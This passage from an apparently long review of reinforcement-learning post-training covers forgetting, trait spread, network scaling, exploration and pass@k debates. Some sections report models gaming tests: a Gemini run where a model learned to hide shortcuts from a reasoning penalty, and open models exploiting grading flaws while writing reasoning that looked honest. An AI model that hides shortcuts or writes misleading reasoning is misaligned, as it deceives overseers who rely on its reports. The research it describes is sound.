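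A small digit-recognition task made it possible to look for the cause. The network had to label each digit, but any even label was accepted for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit. KL divergence from the starting network explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an earlier task, recognising clothing. For language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. These figures use KL(π₀ ‖ π), the opposite direction to the one in the theorem, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the digit task.

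The training data mattered more than the algorithm. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence from the original model preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. In the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results support the view that the bias comes from training on the model's own outputs. They cover moderate-sized models, and they do not show that the solution nearest the original model is simple or is what the developers wanted.

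### Habits that come along with success

A solution close to the starting model can keep that model's bad habits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread during training although the reward ignores it. If ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an output, and s measures how strongly the output shows the trait, then

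change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and flattery appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 40% of all answers. If an update raises accuracy to 60% without changing the rate of flattery within either group, flattery rises to 44% of all answers. At perfect accuracy it would reach 60%, even though training never rewarded flattery itself.

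In a simulation with 8,192 prompt-answer pairs, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward fixed while varying how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it was associated with answer quality. The trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and the suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The equation closely tracked changes in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. Since the equation is an identity, the agreement shows that the estimates were accurate but doesn't explain why a trait and success went together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

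Training on a narrow task can also have broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers rewarded reasoning models for inaccurate answers, and the models began to misbehave in other ways. Models trained only to be helpful were affected more than models that also had safety training. Because the reward only scores each answer, the researchers suggest that training may draw on a general pattern of misbehaviour that the model already represents. However, rewarding inaccurate answers is itself a harmful objective, so the broad misbehaviour may partly reflect what the reward encouraged.

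Results from other models are less consistent, and show that the same kind of reward can generalise differently in different models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models, which regularly learned to exploit flaws in how their programs were graded. Some then misbehaved badly in other tests, but not reliably. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded good traits such as truthfulness, and one open model also improved on tests in areas that the training had not covered. Other models improved much less, perhaps because they had less room to improve or because the training data was not good enough for them.

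### The Gemini training error

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training mistake at Google. Developers penalised a model for shortcuts, meaning ways of passing a task's checks without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

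According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801.

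In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in what the model wrote. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. It is also only partly evidence about inductive bias. An unmentioned shortcut avoids the penalty and still earns the reward for passing the task, while an honest attempt that fails earns less, so the reward itself favoured hiding shortcuts on tasks the model could not otherwise solve. Inductive bias decides the outcome only where an honest solution would have earned just as much.

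Reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets shortcuts. In some of the experiments with openly available models, the researchers added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Models trained with this penalty still learned to exploit the grading, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning kept most of the text close to what the starting model would have written, while the model changed only the part that earned the reward.

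## Do larger networks make better reinforcement learners?

A wider or deeper network can usually compute everything a smaller one can, and more. Larger networks have generally performed better in vision and language. But agents that control simulated robots from joint angles and similar measurements long used only two to five layers, because larger networks often scored lower or diverged. The best policy a larger network can represent is at least as good as the best a smaller one can, so the larger networks that did worse must have lost more through poorer experience or training than they gained from being able to represent more policies.

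A common explanation is that rewards carry too little information to train many weights, as Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues note in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). An episode that ends in either success or failure provides at most one bit, however large the network is. Recent experiments have also found more specific causes, several of which researchers can fix without giving the agent extra reward.

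### The junction between encoder and dense layers

An agent that plays Atari games first processes the screen with an encoder, a stack of convolutional layers. The encoder outputs a set of feature maps, each a small grid of numbers showing where some pattern appears. The standard network flattens these maps into one list and passes it to a dense layer, in which every unit has a separate weight for each number.

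Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this junction between the encoder and the dense layers causes most of the performance loss in larger networks. They trained Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with several later improvements, on 20 games for 200 million steps. Enlarging every layer fourfold lowered its scores. Widening only the first dense layer, to reach the same total number of weights, lowered them by almost the same amount. The dense layers also had far more dormant units than the encoder, a sign of plasticity loss.

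The proposed remedy, global average pooling, replaces each feature map with its average. If the encoder outputs 32 maps of 11 by 11 numbers and the dense layer has 512 units, pooling reduces the number of weights between them from 1,982,464 to 16,384. With pooling, enlarging the network raised scores instead of lowering them, and the improvement over the standard network held across 60 games. Adding layers to the encoder also helped, although it had hurt the standard network.

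Pooling reduces the set of functions the network can represent. The standard network could compute the same average by giving every position in a map the same weight, so it can represent every policy that the pooled network can. Its lower scores therefore can't come from a lack of capacity. Earlier remedies, such as pruning connections during training, also reduce the number of weights at this junction. Sokar and Castro found that pruning only there worked better than pruning the whole network.

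### Normalised and residual architectures

Agents that receive measurements instead of images don't have this junction, but their larger networks failed too. Two architectures from 2024, BRO and SimBa, made such networks much easier to enlarge. Both build on SAC and use residual connections, which add a block's input h to its output:

new h = h + F(h)

If F is close to zero, the block passes its input on almost unchanged, so an extra block does little harm before it has learned something useful. The connection also gives the gradient a direct path to the early layers. In a plain network where each of 64 layers shrinks the gradient by 10%, only about 0.1% of it reaches the first layer.

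Both architectures also normalise activity inside the network. *SimBa* (2024) reports that SAC with its architecture kept improving on three humanoid tasks as the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while plain networks did not improve consistently. The paper attributes the difference to its architecture's stronger bias towards simple functions. A successor, SimbaV2, keeps the weights from growing without limit by rescaling them to a fixed length after every update.

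Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which parts of an agent need which remedies. Their agent had an encoder that learned by predicting the next state and reward, a critic that learned values by bootstrapping, and an actor that learned the policy. They varied one part at a time on two difficult tasks, making a simulated dog run and making a simulated humanoid run.

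Without layer normalisation, the rank of the encoder's features collapsed, and the agent failed to learn. Adding layer normalisation, with no other change, prevented the collapse. A collapsed encoder may give two different postures nearly the same features, so the critic can't distinguish them. Other weights in the same network would keep the postures distinct, so the failure isn't a limit on what the network can represent.

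Larger encoders also needed residual connections, and with both remedies they improved steadily with size. Critics with every connection in place got worse as they grew, even in the best architecture. They did better when Ma and colleagues removed 60% of the connections and regularly replaced the weakest of the rest. The actor did best when the team removed 60% of its connections at random before training and kept the same connections throughout, because changing them during training made the policy unstable. By treating each part differently, the team successfully trained an agent with 362 million parameters, a size at which the original version failed completely.

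### Learning values by classification

The critic's difficulties may come partly from its loss function. A value network usually minimises the squared difference between its estimate and a bootstrapped target. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother and colleagues trained it as a classifier instead. They divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network output a probability for each. Its value estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bins. If the bins are whole numbers, the simplest version turns a target of 6.4 into a probability of 60% for 6 and 40% for 7.

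The network then minimises the cross-entropy between its own probabilities and the target probabilities. With squared error, the gradient at the output grows in proportion to the error, so one very wrong target can change the weights a lot. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is always between -1 and 1. This may make learning more stable when the targets are noisy and keep shifting.

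Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues cite this work as a sign that classification helps deeper networks learn. They also judge that BRO, SimBa and the classification loss mostly brought small improvements on tasks that small networks could already partly do.

### A thousand layers

Wang and colleagues looked for larger gains in tasks where the agent must reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze, without demonstrations or any reward for partial progress. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which turns the agent's own episodes into a classification problem. One network converts a state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a possible goal. For each state and action, the networks must pick out a state that came later in the same episode from 512 candidates. The other candidates come from other episodes. The networks do this by making the two lists similar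 when one state leads to the other. The policy learns to choose actions that make the list for the current state and action close to the goal's list.

An episode that never reaches its goal still provides many labelled examples, because the agent always reaches some later state. The labels come from recorded events instead of value estimates, so the method doesn't bootstrap. The team combined it with residual connections, layer normalisation and a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and deepened all the networks from 4 layers to 64.

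| Task | Steps near the goal, 4 layers | Steps near the goal, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Robot arm, hard bin-picking | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Deeper networks improved performance in all ten tasks the team tried, by factors of 1.8 to about 1,000. The largest factor is misleading because it comes from the humanoid's big maze, where the shallow agent almost never reached the goal and the deep one was near it for only 6% of each 1,000-step episode.

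Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4-layer networks, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 layers it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid trained with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Performance there kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network had to stay at 512 because its loss exploded early in training at the full depth. Training the 1,024-layer version took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

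Adding depth also improved performance with fewer extra weights than adding width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. On the humanoid task without a maze, going from 4 layers to 8 improved performance more than making the layers eight times wider, even though the extra width multiplies the number of weights by about 64.

The learning method matters as much as the architecture. SAC and TD3, which bootstrap, gained nothing from more than 4 layers on the same tasks. In the two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer contrastive agents did no better than an ordinary SAC agent. Depth also rarely helped when the agent learned from a fixed dataset. In two of three such environments, increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers drastically reduced performance.

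### Better learning or better data?

A deeper network could do better because it learns more from the same experience, or because it plays better and so gathers more useful experience. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with three networks. A collector network acted in the environment and stored its experience. A deep network and a shallow network trained only on that stored experience, so both had the same data.

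When the collector was deep (for example, 32 layers), the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. When the collector was shallow (for example, 4 layers), both learners did about equally badly. The deep network therefore made better use of good data but couldn't compensate when the data covered too little of the environment. In ordinary training the two effects reinforce each other, because a network that learns more also explores more.

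Wang and colleagues attribute the deep learner's advantage to expressivity, but the experiment doesn't show that the shallow network couldn't represent a good policy. Suitable weights may have existed that training on the same data failed to find. Rusu and colleagues separated these two explanations on Atari by training small networks to copy a good player. A similar test here would show how much of the deep learner's advantage comes from representation.

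Other tests show what the shallow networks failed to learn. In one maze, the four-legged robot has to start by moving away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. In another test, agents trained only on goals up to 3 units from the start and then had to reach goals up to 6 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest of these new goals, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

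### Trading network size against experience

Bootstrapping agents can also benefit from larger networks if other settings change with the size. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) trained BRO and SimbaV2 agents on simulated robots, with networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide. It also varied the batch size and the number of gradient updates per environment step (σ).

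A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so the network fits its current targets more closely. In small networks, this closer fit often increased the error on transitions held out from training. Fu and colleagues attribute this to interference between situations, which is stronger in small networks and distorts the values used to compute the next targets. Larger networks can therefore use larger batches.

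To check this, the researchers trained a second value network to fit the targets that the main network produced. The second network, whatever its size, had a higher held-out error when the main network was small, but even a fairly small second network could match a large main network's targets well. A large network therefore helps a bootstrapping agent partly by producing better training targets.

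The largest batch size that avoids this problem roughly follows

B ≈ a / (σᵅ × (1 + b/Nᵝ))

where N is the model size and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The best batch size rises with N but levels off at a/σᵅ, and it falls as the number of updates per step increases. With eight updates per step, it differed by a factor of about 40 between model sizes. The formula's predictions were off by 49% on average, but this mattered little. Even batches 8 to 16 times larger than predicted increased the amount of data needed by only 30%.

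For the amount of data needed to reach a given return, Fu and colleagues fitted

D ≈ D_min + (c/σ)^κ + (d/N)^λ

where c, d, κ and λ are further positive constants. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, had earlier found the same relation for a fixed model size, without the last term. The computation needed is proportional to σ × N × D, so saving data through more updates or a larger network usually costs more computation.

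Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs 100 + 100/σ + 100/N thousand steps of data, where N is in millions of parameters. With σ = 1 and N = 1, it needs 300,000 steps. Raising either σ or N to 4 reduces this to 225,000, while raising both to 2 reduces it to 200,000 and takes less total computation. No combination gets below 100,000 steps, because the agent needs some experience however well it uses it.

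The real fits show a similar pattern. With the same amount of computation, increasing only the model size required 11% more data on average than the best mix of larger models and more updates, and increasing only the number of updates required 26% more. The data formula's average error was 10% on the settings used to fit it and 18% on settings beyond them. The fits come from BRO and SimbaV2, which already include the architectural changes that make large networks trainable, so they don't imply that enlarging any given network will make it learn faster.

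### Why rankings change with the amount of data

If more capacity also means more to learn, the best agent after a long training run may not be the best after a short one. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, supports this with a theorem about linear value functions. It builds on an earlier result that, ignoring logarithms and constants, the average shortfall per episode in the hardest environments is proportional to

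d/√K + I√d

where d is the number of features, K is the number of episodes, and I, the inherent Bellman error, measures how far the class is from Bellman completeness. The first term is the cost of learning d weights, which shrinks with experience. The second is the cost of the class's own errors, which more episodes can't reduce.

For a small class with d = 10 and I = 0.01, the formula gives 0.042 after a million episodes and 0.033 after 100 million. For a large class with d = 100 and I = 0.0001, it gives 0.101 and 0.011, so the large class has the higher value after a million episodes but the lower one after 100 million.

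Korkmaz also compared seven relatives of DQN on Atari with 100,000 interactions, about two hours of play, and with the usual 200 million frames, about 500 times as much. Three of them, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn the distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. Researchers had developed these three with plentiful data, where they did best, and later studies of learning from little data used similar methods as baselines. With 100,000 interactions, however, the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, had the highest median score, at 23% of human level. C51 scored 9% and IQN 5%.

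This omission made some later progress look larger than it was. The paper introducing DrQ, which adds image augmentation to a dueling network, reported an 82% improvement over a distributional method. According to Korkmaz, DrQ improved on the plain dueling network by only 11%, and a later reimplementation of DrQ did worse than the dueling network.

The size of the reversal depends on how one averages scores across games. Double-DQN and C51 had slightly higher mean scores than the dueling network. The results support the claim that the ranking of algorithms can change with the amount of data, which is weaker than Korkmaz's conclusion that performance with plentiful data gives no information about performance with little. The algorithms also differ in what they predict, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

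In Korkmaz's theorem, a richer function class needs more data, while Fu and colleagues found that larger networks needed less. The two results concern different kinds of capacity. A linear learner has to estimate a separate weight for each feature, so it needs more data with every feature added. A wider neural network can need less data because it learns better features and produces better targets.

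### Algorithms and compute in language models

Better methods have also driven much of the recent progress in language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

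Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the network. Pretraining a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. A budget of 10²⁶ operations could therefore train 100 billion parameters on about 167 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion. Kaplan's figures don't show whether the networks grew.

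Better data can also improve efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, far below the scale of current models, better data made pretraining 12 times more efficient, while better architectures, optimisers and other recipe changes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

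## Does pretraining a language model remove the exploration limit?

An agent that starts from random weights may never find the reward in a combination lock, but a pretrained language model starts from a much better policy. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Choosing tokens at random would produce that answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, while a pretrained model might answer correctly once in 30. Pretraining therefore leaves far less searching for reinforcement learning to do. But the model still has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can improve it. Researchers disagree about how far that improvement can go beyond what the base model could already do.

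### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage:

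advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore gets +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a set of attempts a zero-advantage group. The reward then has no effect on the update, so the model is least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn.

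If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is about 25% for p = 3.5% and 4% for p = 0.48%. If p is one in a million, about one group in 125,000 contains a success.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting probability directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The task was to produce one exact quotation from a film. The team made two altered versions of each of four open Qwen models. Fine-tuning on the quotation made one version more likely to produce it, and training against the quotation reduced the other version's probability to almost zero. The team then trained all the models, including the originals, by reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only for the complete quotation.

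| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Boosted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The suppressed versions all started at 0% and stayed there. The largest unmodified model learned nothing, while the smallest boosted one learned the task well, so network size did not determine the outcome. Each boosted model had the same architecture as its unmodified version, so the failures came from the starting weights rather than a lack of capacity.

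The model that started at 0.48% raised its success rate about twentyfold, and a longer run might have taken it further, although Clay and colleagues describe it as a failure. A measured rate of 0% also doesn't mean that success was impossible, because after no successes in 10,000 samples, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that probability, only about one in 400 groups of eight would contain a success.

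The team then tried a dense reward, based on how many single-character edits would turn the model's output into the quotation. One missing letter in a 19-character phrase, for example, gives a reward of 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. With this reward, the model that started at 0.48% reached 48.8%, and the one that started at 0.31% reached 7.0%. But the dense reward worked worse than the sparse one for a model that already had a good chance of success, probably because a near miss gets almost the same reward as the exact quotation.

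A second experiment used a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. The lines contain 67 and 51 solutions and share the point (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

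The dense reward gave partial credit for five milestones, such as factorising the equation, counting the solutions on one line and subtracting the shared point. Later milestones earned more than earlier ones, to encourage further progress. A larger language model judged which milestones each attempt reached. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer in 128 samples.

| Training | Boosted | Unmodified | Suppressed |
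|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Dense reward helped the unmodified model a great deal, much as labels for intermediate steps made parity learnable. With dense reward, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer, 117. An attempt earned 0.6 for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118, which counts the shared point twice, so the suppressed model had apparently relearned much of the method.

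Models with similar starting probabilities can improve by very different amounts under sparse reward. It raised one model's success rate on the quotation from 3.5% to 99.9%, but raised another's on the AIME problem only from 3.9% to 10.2%. This may be because the quotation is a single short string, whereas a correct derivation is long and can take many forms, so rewarding one gives less information about which of its steps to repeat.

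Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach a model new behaviour, and report that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one used for fine-tuning. But the milestones came from the known solution to this one problem, so the people who designed the reward had already done much of the exploration. The unmodified model could also solve the problem, succeeding in 3.9% of attempts. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 92% of the time, which is as often as the trained model succeeded in a single attempt.

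### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something the models could already do. Clay and colleagues propose that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive the most random rewards and become even more likely. If the model's usual answers in that subject are correct, its score goes up.

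They tested the idea by training two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3, with random rewards between 0 and 1. Each model trained on either a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts or a broad set of 10,000 prompts. On the narrow set, Qwen's mathematics scores rose, as Shao and colleagues had found. On the broad set, Qwen barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

OLMo did not benefit from either set. Broad training made its outputs more random, and after about 400 steps its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed. Narrow training made its outputs slightly less random, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores in general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

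The proposed explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo. A model that already gets 86% of problems right should improve if training only makes its usual answers more common. Perhaps its usual answers to the 100 training prompts were worse than its answers to GSM8K. The theory also has a gap. When every answer has the same expected reward, the exact policy gradient is zero, because making one answer more likely makes equally valuable ones less likely. Any consistent sharpening must therefore come from chance fluctuations or from details of the algorithm, and Clay and colleagues deliberately excluded differences between algorithms from their study.

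### How much the base model has to cover

For a language model, coverage is the probability that the base model gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coverage coefficient:

C = max over prompts x and responses y of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the base model and π\* is the policy that maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), for moving away from the base model. C is roughly how many responses one must draw from the base model before a good one appears.

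Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least about

min(C, exp(R/β))

samples, where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential term is about 485 million. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, C is about 1,000. If it solves the problem once in a trillion attempts, C reaches the limit of 485 million. Even π\* would then give the correct answer only 0.05% of the time, because the penalty makes a larger change too costly. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, describe the result as a choice between a base model that already covers good responses and a brute-force search at exponential cost.

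This limit applies to computation, not to the number of answers someone has to check. An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus and needs only a modest number of checked answers even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues introduce a method that needs few checks and runs efficiently when coverage is good. It draws many candidates from the base model and uses them to narrow the search before requesting rewards. The proofs cover a simplified model in which only the last layer's weights change.

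Exploring in smaller steps can shorten the search. Suppose a good response has 100 tokens, and the base model gives each one half the probability that π\* does. The base model then produces the whole response 2¹⁰⁰ times less often than π\* does. Under extra assumptions about the value function, Foster and colleagues prove that if an algorithm explores partial responses, the amount of exploration it needs can depend on how well the base model covers single tokens instead of whole responses.

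Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage in the first place. They replace the single worst ratio with a coverage profile, which compares the model with a reference policy that responds well:

Cov_N = share of the reference policy's responses that the model gives at most 1/N as often

Suppose the model produces 90% of these responses a tenth as often as the reference does, and the remaining 10% a ten-thousandth as often. The profile at N = 100 is then 10%. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For training methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

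Pretraining is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which can be a poor guide to coverage. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, so one very bad prediction can dominate it. If an outcome occurs once in 1,000 cases and is missing from a small training set, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The loss is then infinite, even though the model covers 99.9% of cases. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse.

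Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves the loss, and that coverage does not have to get worse as responses get longer. This helps explain why pretraining makes exploration much easier. But they assume that the pretraining data contains good responses to the task reasonably often, so their proof offers no guarantee for a problem whose solution is absent from the data.

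Pretraining also does not ensure that a model will explore well when it acts. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a limited number of queries to find the best point in a hidden environment, such as the highest-valued node in a tree. Some branches looked promising early on but led nowhere. With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 62% as high as a simple program that mixed random exploration with following high values. Models tended to commit to a branch too early, and they did better when the researchers split the same number of queries among several independent runs. More recent models may explore better than the ones in this test.

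### Do base models catch up?

The main dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning raises pass@1, but that base models catch up when k is large and often overtake the trained models. They also found that the base models could already generate the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current methods achieve, and that six popular algorithms fell well short of it. Distillation from a stronger teacher, however, could add new reasoning patterns.

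Training that makes a model more consistent can raise its pass@1 but lower its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

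Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern on 120 AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning, the same model after it, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid uses the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models prefer different ones, which happens at about 4% of positions. The remaining tokens come from the base model.

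| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

In the team's main experiment, with 16 attempts per problem, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" made the base model worse, so the benefit depends on making the right choice in context.

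The hybrid solved more problems than the trained model at k = 256, which suggests that the trained model lost more variety than its useful decisions required. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval, −0.3 to 10.7 points, includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could not have written, since no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model can generate.

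### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

Other researchers have reported gains even at large k. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues improved average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over five base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

Their method first samples the model 256 times on each problem to find the limit of its ability. The team then chooses ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve. The model trains briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems before GRPO continues on problems of suitable difficulty. The whole process runs three times. Because the teacher's solutions add information from outside the model, the gain does not show what reinforcement learning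 can do alone, but it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models without worked solutions on artificial logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules and asks which of several statements follows from them. The researchers could set the depth D of the proof and the kinds of logical rule it needed. The number of training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy followed

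T ∝ D^γ

with γ between 1.05 for simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the training needed by a factor of 2 to 6. If the model had to find a complete proof by chance, the cost would grow exponentially with depth. Starting with easier problems made training cheaper still.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's reasoning, but the set-up avoids the hardest exploration problem. The questions are multiple choice, so even a guess sometimes earns a reward, and groups with no success should be rare.

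How a task presents information can matter just as much. Language models normally choose their next step from everything they have written so far. Yuan and Xie instead showed a model the current state of a puzzle after each move, as predicted by a separately trained model. With the same reinforcement learning algorithm, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. On Sudoku, where the ordinary method already reached 92.3%, it rose to 97.1%. At least some of the apparent limit on these puzzles came from making the model reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

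### Mostly reliability, with a little new reach

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked more closely at what the trained models had gained. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered correctly after training but had failed before training, when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers instead sampled answers from the model before training, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts and was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt.

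A short training run mainly taught another small model to present answers in the required format. The share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less. Continuing the training for 2,000 steps raised the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues interpret as a modest improvement in reasoning. These models had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and GSM8K is easy enough that a base model would probably solve most of it eventually.

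Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models from which they had started. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

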